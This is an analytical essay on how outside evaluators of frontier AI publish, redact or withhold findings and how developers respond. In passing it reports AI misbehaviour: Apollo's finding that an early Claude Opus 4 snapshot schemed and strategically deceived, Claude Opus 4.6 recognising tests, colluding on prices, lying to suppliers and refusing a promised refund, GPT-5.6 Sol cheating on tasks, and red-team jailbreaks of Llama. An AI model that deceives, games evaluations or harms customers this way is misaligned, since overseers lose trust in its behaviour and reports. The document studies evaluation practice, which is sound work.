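Publishing that evidence would let companies learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which they find hard to do privately for legal and social reasons. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from faster AI development, help set safety standards. And it would expose bad evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, outsiders can hardly tell whether it investigated properly, so a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

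Cotra thinks METR got fairly close to this ideal in its report on the Hugging Face incident, although it did not publish its prompts or code. The acceleration assessment fell well short. Much of the difference is probably due to the subject matter. Explaining how AI agents attacked a platform does little to help other developers build better models, but explaining how Anthropic sped up its research might help them a lot.

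### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

This was also the core of Anthropic's defence. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that it would be wrong to reveal exactly what was driving the speed-up, because the information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He believed that Anthropic had decided correctly, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised that it would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress.

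Commercial secrecy alone is a weak reason to withhold evidence about a potentially catastrophic risk, and Anthropic had a particular interest in protecting its secrets because it was about to offer its shares to the public. A better reason is that the redacted data could give other developers a roadmap. If the data showed, for example, that one way of organising AI agents accounted for half the acceleration, other developers could copy it, and everyone would have less time to prepare for more capable models.

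The argument for redacting details that could give competitors a roadmap gets stronger as AI speeds up research, because the details become more useful to them. The public would then see the least evidence when the acceleration was most dangerous.

The argument is also a stronger reason to hide the causes of the acceleration than to hide its size. Yet METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Such estimates might have revealed the causes, but only people who have seen the redacted material can judge this.

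Anthropic could let a second evaluator study the same data in confidence. This would help show whether METR's interpretation was unusual, without revealing anything to competitors. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but it would have two independent judgements to rely on instead of one.

METR's conclusions influenced people even though most of the evidence was not public. Mowshowitz writes that the report led many people to expect faster progress, though his own views changed little because he already took the companies' statements about acceleration seriously. So METR's reputation and the published benchmark data were together enough to change minds. A reputable evaluator can therefore inform the public about secret evidence, but it can also mislead them if its judgement is poor, and redaction makes such a mistake harder to catch.

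### The negotiations over embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators and offered them more freedom to publish than a broad redaction right allows. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control, two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to competitors. Proposed safeguards included having employees observe the embedded teams as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

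Both safeguards could make evaluations worse. Staff may be less willing to discuss problems while a colleague is watching, and a ban on working for two companies at once would further limit the supply of experienced evaluators, who are already few. But the companies' fear is reasonable, because METR has worked with most of the leading developers, and a researcher who has seen one company's methods cannot forget them when working with the next.

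By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic told Reuters that it was inaccurate to describe it as seeking significant control in all of its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, it had made clear that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship.

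OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This may be true of its newer agreements, but the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require approval before publication. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

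Evaluators had demanded independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. The White House accord the companies signed that month committed them to independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work, so the two sides had to settle the terms themselves.

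On 14 October, METR made a more detailed proposal for keeping the public informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

A developer can weaken an evaluation in each of these areas without vetoing anything. If a manager sits in on an interview, the employee may hold back. If the company takes months to review a report, the findings may be out of date. And if the evaluator cannot disclose what it was unable to see, readers may assume that it saw everything.

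### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute or training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

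Access and publication rights vary with the evaluator's tier, as Reuters reported:

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | None named | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest | METR | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the middle tier |

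Anthropic has kept the right to approve what some evaluators publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once this review was finished.

Such a trial period makes sense for a company that has to find out whether it can trust an evaluator with dangerous information, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable. To publish a very critical review, SecureBio needs permission from the company that will decide whether it moves past the trial period.

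It is less clear what Faculty, the Accenture business, may publish. Anthropic said only that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It added that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

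Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but a joint investment on this scale gives it a strong interest in continuing the partnership.

### What METR's embedded team may publish

METR's six embedded employees have the most freedom under the new system. They may publish their findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance.

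Reports differ on what may be redacted. UA.News lists customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture, but Reuters describes the same three categories as information that METR cannot see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* agrees with Reuters but adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR might therefore be denied some architecture details and allowed to see others that it cannot publish.

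If Anthropic redacts information only after METR has seen it, METR can still take it into account and tell readers whether its conclusions depend on it. METR can't do this with information Anthropic withholds from it. It can at most report that it was refused access, and it may never learn that a relevant document exists.

It is also unclear whether the categories for redaction include compute and training information, which Anthropic described as commercially sensitive in the same announcement. If they do, a report by the embedded team on the pace of research could lose as much evidence as the November assessment did; otherwise, the team could publish much of what Anthropic removed from that assessment. Until this is known, the public can't judge whether the categories are as "narrow" as promised.

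METR may object publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far. It can explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified, without revealing the information. For example, METR could write that Anthropic had deleted a description of a security incident, that the description contained no customer data or other protected information, and that one of METR's conclusions depended on it.

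None of the published descriptions mentions an independent person who would settle such a dispute. The right to object seems to work through publicity, since Anthropic can insist on a redaction but may then have to defend it to journalists, investors and politicians. This should deter the most blatant abuses but is less useful against a long series of small, debatable cuts, because METR would have to decide each time whether objecting was worth a public argument. METR set a high bar for contesting redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* to preserve its relationships with the companies, and it now has more access to lose.

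The embedded team also works under strict confidentiality. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but most of the team's colleagues cannot check how it interpreted the confidential evidence. If Anthropic redacts that evidence from the public report, very few people will be able to spot a mistake.

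Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks. Regulators do this because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, and the same is true of an AI developer. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decided what METR could see.

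### Different terms at the same time

On 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a review conducted under the old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had begun the work before the announcement and expected different terms in future.

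METR published one review subject to Anthropic's veto and, sixteen days later, an assessment from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Meanwhile, METR's embedded team was working under a third set of terms, which gave Anthropic no veto and narrower redaction rights. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each report to know how freely METR could write.

The review where the developer had the strongest rights lost nothing to redaction, while the assessment where the developer had weaker rights lost most of its best evidence. This is probably because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the acceleration team had seen a great deal of raw data about the company's research. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare how open developers are, since a company that shows an evaluator very little has little to redact.

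### OpenAI's promise of editorial independence

OpenAI said in September that, for editorial independence, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and should disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest. It said assessors should control their findings, though developers could still protect sensitive information.

OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident, an early example of how it handles redactions in a serious case. The two organisations told readers that they had also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been lost. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts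 only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Emphasis and tone affect how alarming a finding sounds, and a redaction statement that covers only missing information would not reveal changes to them. Readers know about the influence in this case because the evaluators disclosed it.

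## Findings that go unpublished, are summarised by the developer, or are withdrawn

When a developer redacts a report, readers still know that the report exists. Some findings are never published, because the developer withdraws from the evaluation or a government body shelves the finished report. Others reach the public only in the developer's words, or in a milder form than the evidence might support.

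### Silent exits

The companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could "exit silently" until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with them.

The timing of this deadline matters most, because each company received METR's private report before it and could see the findings before deciding whether to stay. Companies may drop out before testing for many reasons, but once they know the results, those with bad results have the most reason to leave.

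Suppose five companies join such an exercise and the one with the weakest monitoring withdraws after reading its private report. The evaluator then publishes an accurate account of the other four. Readers who take that account as representative of the industry will think monitoring is better than it is.

There is no evidence that any company used the option to withdraw. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed to the end, but the public record would look the same if a fifth company had joined and left.

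METR had a reasonable motive for letting companies leave its pilot quietly. A company without that option may refuse to join, and then the evaluator learns nothing about it. METR could still have announced at the start which companies had joined, while letting them leave at any time. This would probably have put off some companies, but the public could then have noticed if one left.

### NIST's unpublished report

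Government bodies also withhold findings. In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, held a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an investigation by WIRED, reports that about 40 researchers attacked four systems, including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar generator, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

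Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the companies that owned the systems applied to take part, and that the organisers chose the testers from the top scorers in an earlier online round with 457 entrants.

NIST never published the report of the testers' findings. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the explanation for why the report was withheld depends largely on anonymous sources.

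Nothing in these accounts suggests that a developer blocked the report. Government evaluators don't need developers' fees, but they answer to politicians, which can also keep a finding from the public.

Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers could have learned about the weaknesses and fixed them. But other businesses that build products on Llama had no report to consult. The testers also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use, so the report NIST withheld included criticism of its own work.

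NIST did release some work from that period. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a related NIST pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations. The pilot's scenarios were tamer, such as meal planning and avoiding spoilers for television programmes.

The public knows about the missing report mainly because dozens of people took part in the exercise and some of them talked to a journalist. If a company quietly withdrew from a confidential evaluation, far fewer people would know, and most of them would be bound by contract to keep quiet.

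### Summaries written by the developer

A finding may reach the public only through the developer's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much it matters who writes the summary.

Anthropic quoted the UK AI Security Institute's conclusions at length. The institute had tested an early version of the model for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. It reported that the model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. The institute also explained the limits of its tests, which might, for example, miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident nobody would catch it.

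Anthropic summarised the work of CAISI, the US testing body, in its own words and gave little detail about the results. It reported no result from CAISI's week-long examination of whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and workable ideas to biology experts. CAISI also tested the model on hundreds of cybersecurity challenges and discovered new vulnerabilities in real software, but Anthropic did not report how many challenges the model solved.

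CAISI may have wanted the results left out, since details about biological weapons or unpatched software could help attackers. But a reader cannot tell whether the government or the developer made that choice, or whether the results were reassuring.

Developers' summaries sometimes include unfavourable findings. Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending-machine business as a test, found that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded on prices and lied to suppliers. Anthropic reported this, included a passage in which the model justified not paying a customer a promised refund of $3.50, and warned customers to be careful about instructing the model to maximise a single measure of success.

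Anthropic added that the test's instructions were unusually direct in encouraging such behaviour. This context is useful, and Andon Labs might well agree with it, but a developer that writes the summary also decides which findings need context and how much to give.

Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to try to keep its findings from being taken out of context. Readers can then also check the developer's summary against the original. However, Anthropic's October 2026 terms require SecureBio to get approval before publishing.

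### Evaluators whom the developer does not name

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had more than a dozen biology experts test whether the model could speed up the development of a biological threat. Anthropic gave their fields, such as virology and immunology, but not their names or employers, so readers who want to check its summary do not know whom to ask.

According to Anthropic, the experts "generally agreed" that the model made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new ideas. Anthropic then combined their findings with its own risk modelling and estimated that the help the model could give an attacker was below the threshold for stronger safeguards. Readers don't know whether the experts shared Anthropic's judgement about the risk, or what those who disagreed with the majority thought.

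Some experts have good reasons to stay anonymous. They may not want it known that they know how to make dangerous pathogens, or their employers may forbid publicity. A developer could still disclose how many experts dissented, whether it paid them, and whether they approved its description of their views.

### Claims that the evaluator leaves out

An evaluator that writes its own report may still hold back, as METR did with some unflattering claims in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

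METR judged these claims to be both weakly supported and irrelevant, and such claims do not belong in any report. But an evaluator might apply this standard more strictly to criticism than to praise. Suppose it has ten observations that it cannot fully defend, five favourable to the company and five unfavourable. If it keeps three of the favourable ones and drops all the unfavourable ones, the report will be too favourable even if every sentence in it is true.

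METR did not say it had done this, and it stands by its conclusions. An outsider would need METR's notes and drafts to tell how much its wish to stay on good terms with the companies affected its choices.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators may avoid findings or disclosures that could make them lose access to future models, even if nobody threatens them. If media coverage of a frank report leads to a public backlash against the company, the evaluator may soften its next one.

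*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may also soften findings if they become close to the developer's staff, which is more likely when they share an office for months. It warns against giving the developer too much control over evaluators' notes and records, which may be the only evidence that a finding was once more critical.

### Declining to give a verdict

Sometimes an evaluator finishes its tests but cannot draw a conclusion from them. Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. That suspicion may have improved the model's behaviour, so the results were only weak evidence that it was aligned.

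Apollo expected designing better experiments to take significant time and decided not to give a formal assessment. It co-wrote the summary in Anthropic's system card, which tells readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic had published the card by 6 February, less than two weeks after Apollo got the second version. A longer testing period might have led to a formal assessment.

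The UK institute's results support Apollo's caution. In the institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated less often than Opus 4.5 did (2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0%), but it was better at recognising tests. When shown two conversations and asked which was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Apollo may have seen the model mention evaluation so often because the two evaluators used different tests.

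Apollo's summary gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how often the model suspected it was being tested. METR published more when cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made the model's time horizon hard to estimate. It estimated the time horizon in three ways, counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures, counting them as successes, and discarding them. R&D World reported that discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The width of that interval helps explain why METR did not consider any of its numbers robust.

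When an evaluator declines to give a verdict, publishing that decision is useful because other evaluators learn that a method has stopped working. If Anthropic had left Apollo out of the system card, readers would have seen the UK institute's mostly reassuring results without learning that another evaluator considered its own tests uninformative.

### Corrections and retractions

Evaluators also make mistakes. METR lists its estimates of models' time horizons on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a dated log of changes. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that had affected its measurements.

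For each model, METR estimates the probability *p* of completing a task that takes a skilled human time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, since the probability is one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter β determines how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer. METR's calculation had mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, and a shallower curve falls to one half at a longer task length, so their time horizons came out too high.

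METR (2026) explained that the correction reduced its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An estimate of 15 hours, for example, could have dropped to 12.

METR also examined judgement calls that could reasonably have gone the other way. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. The error METR had fixed was therefore smaller than the uncertainty that remained.

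A review can also go out of date when the developer changes the document it covers. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one for the 11 February text and one for the revised text of 3 March. Both include an appendix on the differences between the two reviews, and METR promised to update the review again if Anthropic's public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinions. SecureBio also promises to publish errata when it finds errors or changes its mind.

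There appears to be no documented case of an evaluator fully withdrawing a published finding about an AI model. This may be because evaluators' findings have held up well, but outsiders can rarely prove a finding wrong if it depends on an unreleased model or redacted evidence. METR's time horizons are easier to check than most findings because METR publishes its analysis code and data, yet it was METR itself that announced an error in them.

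### How selective publication distorts the record

Missing reports can distort the record. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 evaluations and 30 of them find a serious problem. If half of those 30 reports and 90% of the other 70 are published, about 19% of the published reports (15 of 78) will describe a serious problem, compared with 30% of all the evaluations.

| | Carried out | Published | Missing |
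|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Favourable | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 22 |

Of the 78 reports that readers can see, 15 (19%) are adverse, compared with 30% of all reports. The public record leaves out half of the serious problems, even though it looks fairly complete because it includes more than three quarters of all reports.

Unpublished findings distort the overall picture when adverse and favourable reports are published at different rates. If 30 of 100 reports were adverse and 10% of each kind were published, readers would see 3 adverse reports among 10, the correct proportion. A developer that publishes few evaluations may therefore give a fairer picture than one that publishes most of them but withholds the adverse ones.

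A public register could reveal part of what is missing. Evaluators would enter each evaluation when it began, before anyone knew the result, much as researchers register clinical trials of drugs. Readers would see that evaluators had begun 100 evaluations and that 22 had produced no public report. They could then work out that between 15% (if all 22 were favourable) and 37% (if all 22 were adverse) of the evaluations were adverse, a range that includes the true figure of 30%.

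Without the register, readers can't set such limits because they don't know how many evaluations took place. The register would also let them ask a developer why, for example, six of its ten evaluations had never been published. A company could still leave, but not silently, because its entry would remain.

A register would not reveal softened findings. If evaluators toned down 5 of the 15 published adverse reports until they read as favourable, readers would see only 10 adverse reports among the 78 published, or 13%, and the register would still show 22 reports missing.

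A missing report also would not prove that anyone had suppressed it. METR warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the list had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, among others. METR has limited capacity, and a measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks. A register would be more useful if evaluators also recorded whether they had abandoned an evaluation, found it inconclusive or lacked permission to publish.

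### Legitimate reasons for withholding

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute and published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible, with specific exceptions for information that should stay private. The institute says evaluators should always disclose the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should also explain their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge whether another evaluator should repeat the work.

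The exceptions are mainly for dangerous material, such as ways to get around safeguards, and for test questions, which would lose their value if developers trained later models on them.

In these cases, the institute recommends describing how the evaluator built and checked the test, perhaps with invented examples. It also distinguishes between audiences. A developer may need the details of a vulnerability to fix it, and a government body may receive sensitive material under controls, while the public gets a safer description.

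The Canadian institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced the network's first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure before they start and refer to this in their reports. An evaluator that does this will find it harder to leave out a question because the answer is awkward.

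The network's guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out red teaming and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, which produce some of the most sensitive findings. The Canadian guidance is broader, but does not address what evaluators should do when their contracts prevent them from following the advice.

A third reason to withhold results is that early ones are often unreliable. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. This is sensible, since a wrong number can spread widely before anyone corrects it. But an evaluator that waits until it is certain may publish after the developer has released the model.

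None of these reasons justifies hiding that an evaluation took place. Knowing that SecureBio tested a model's virology knowledge in March gives an attacker almost no help and does not spoil the questions for later models. If the results are unreliable, the evaluator can say so, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.

Commercial secrecy is a better reason for keeping an evaluation private, but only temporarily. An entry in a public register could reveal that a developer had a new model almost ready, which competitors and investors would like to know. The register could keep such entries private until the model's release. It would also need to set a fixed time limit, because a developer could otherwise hide an adverse evaluation indefinitely by never releasing the tested version.

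## How developers fix, or decline to fix, what evaluators find

A developer can act on a finding whether or not it is made public. Two facts about each recommendation or reported fault help in comparing developers' responses. The first is whether the developer made the change in full, made part of it, declined with a reason, or did not respond. The second is whether the evaluator checked the change or only the developer reported it.

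Suppose an evaluator finds that a model helps with a dangerous request in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer retrains the model and reports that the figure has fallen to 2. The developer has adopted the recommendation, but readers have only the developer's own claim that the fix worked. If the evaluator repeats the test on the new version and gets a similar figure, the score becomes "adopted and checked".

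These scores are crude because they give a clearer sentence in a paper the same weight as a retrained model, and because a developer may adopt advice that turns out not to work. Some changes affect only documents, such as Anthropic's revisions to its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 between METR's two reviews.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

The follow-up to the gpt-oss review is the easiest to assess, because OpenAI and METR each published an account of it. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained versions of it for dangerous biology and for cyberattacks, to see how harmful an attacker could make it. OpenAI could not withdraw the model or add safeguards once people had downloaded it, so it had to make any corrections before the release on 5 August 2025.

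OpenAI limited the scope of the review. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope only if it would help bring out dangerous capabilities or add tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It also did not consider people with more resources than the attackers OpenAI had in mind, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and released the result for others to build on.

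METR worked from an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another model OpenAI had trained for misuse in the same way. The reviewers could then question the paper's authors for an hour.

The 14-day limit makes the adoption rate look better. A recommendation for a three-month laboratory study, for example, would have been out of scope, so it could not have counted among those OpenAI declined.

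METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Its table of the results uses four categories, of which "elicitation" means getting a model to show the most it can do:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones made | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Further evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
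| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the rows | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

METR also wrote that OpenAI had indicated in the model card that it incorporated 9 of the 17. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives no separate figure for METR. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, another outside expert, and acted on 11 of them. The nine in the card are the ones it acted on out of 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent.

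METR's total would be nine if it included the urgent request that METR rated as partly addressed, which may explain the discrepancy. The other figures also seem inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, yet they would have to have made six of the 12 urgent ones. Either OpenAI and METR grouped the recommendations differently, or several reviewers made the same request and disagreed about its urgency.

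OpenAI's adoption rate depends on the count used. By its own count, OpenAI adopted 75% of the urgent recommendations and 50% of all recommendations. By METR's count, it adopted 47% of METR's recommendations.

METR's six urgent requests show what "implemented" meant in practice:

| METR's request | What OpenAI did | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA, a biology test, gives robust results | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran all models | Implemented |
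| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computation at test time | Published this for one evaluation | Implemented |
| Clarify what attackers with few resources are assumed to have | Defined its threat model in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
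| Give clear criteria for rating a model "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

METR was generous in counting the third request as adopted. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had added plots for both biology and cyber evaluations, but METR found them for only one evaluation. A stricter reader would count the request as partly adopted, bringing the totals for urgent requests to four adopted and two partly adopted.

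METR checked the changes by reading OpenAI's published paper. Reading the paper is enough to confirm that OpenAI had published a graph or a definition, but it gives weaker evidence that the extra training data brought out the model's full ability. METR could have tested that only by running its own experiments.

Still, the review led OpenAI to add a test similar to ProtocolQA, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. METR cared about ProtocolQA because o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the "High" level, had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests but not on this one. OpenAI built the new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used but not put online, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts, which OpenAI used as an indicative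 threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" even after the hostile training.

### The request for thresholds

OpenAI did not resolve METR's request for clear criteria. It first replied that it decides whether a model is "High" holistically, considering test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning that it had set them before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

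In its model card, OpenAI lists clarifying these criteria among the recommendations it implemented. METR's lower rating is more convincing, because readers of the card still cannot tell which scores would make a model "High".

OpenAI had 19 scientists take the ProtocolQA test, which produced a median expert score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. A future model that scored 48% would pass one baseline and fail the other. Unless OpenAI had disclosed in advance which baseline counts, outsiders could not tell whether it chose the convenient one afterwards. The choice made no difference for gpt-oss on this test, since all the models scored below both baselines.

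Developers have some reason to keep room for judgement, because tests improve and, as METR accepted, fixed thresholds are awkward when a developer adds new tests. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use them.

OpenAI required one material edit before METR published its account, and it concerned the request about thresholds, the only urgent request that METR considered unfinished. In discussing the follow-up, METR had mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI, whose approval METR needed, asked METR to remove the reference because it treats drafts as confidential. The edit didn't change METR's conclusions, but readers lost evidence about how OpenAI had handled the request.

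### Recommendations that OpenAI declined

OpenAI published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap.

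The third was to estimate how much extra help an open model could give an attacker by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless questions it used as stand-ins, so the comparison would reveal little.

None of the three requests matches METR's urgent requests, so other reviewers presumably made them or labelled them urgent. All three count as declined with a reason, and the reasons are specific enough for another expert to dispute.

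OpenAI did not publicly explain why it had not acted on the other eight recommendations. METR reports that OpenAI privately explained why it had declined some of METR's advice. METR can therefore judge those reasons, but the recommendations look unanswered to the public.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave much more drastic advice on Claude Opus 4, after Anthropic contracted it in 2025 to test an early snapshot of the model for sabotage. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, either internally or externally, because it schemed so often when deception would help it reach its goal. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, and judged that its attempts at subversion would probably have failed in practice.

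Anthropic released a later version instead. It had found much the same behaviour in its own tests of the early snapshot, and thought the main cause was that the model obeyed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model). Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It doubted that this was the only cause and changed the model's training in several ways.

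Anthropic reported a large improvement. In one test, it gave the model a system prompt with instructions to run a medical advice app that would help sell sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

However, Anthropic released the final model without having results for it from Apollo's tests. Anthropic believed, based on its own similar scenarios, that the model now behaved roughly like other models on the market. Apollo's advice therefore counts as adopted, but the evidence that the fix worked came from Anthropic.

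Anthropic never received the full details of Apollo's evaluations (Anthropic, 2025), which was one obstacle to a retest. Keeping the details secret protects the tests, but it also meant that Anthropic could not reproduce them exactly and needed Apollo to compare the early snapshot directly with the final model.

Anthropic's substitute had a small weakness. It relied partly on a tool that generates test scenarios automatically, and Anthropic had used the same tool to write a few dozen prompts for training the model. Anthropic disclosed this and argued that the prompts were too few to matter. It saw no appreciable change in behaviour, even in the narrow areas the prompts targeted. This is a reasonable answer, though a retest by Apollo would have made it unnecessary.

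Anthropic also had reason to think Apollo's results overstated the danger. Most of the scenarios included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", none used an ordinary prompt for a helpful and honest assistant, and some had obviously invented company names. But these objections apply less to the comparison between models, and Anthropic itself called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

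### The Hugging Face investigation

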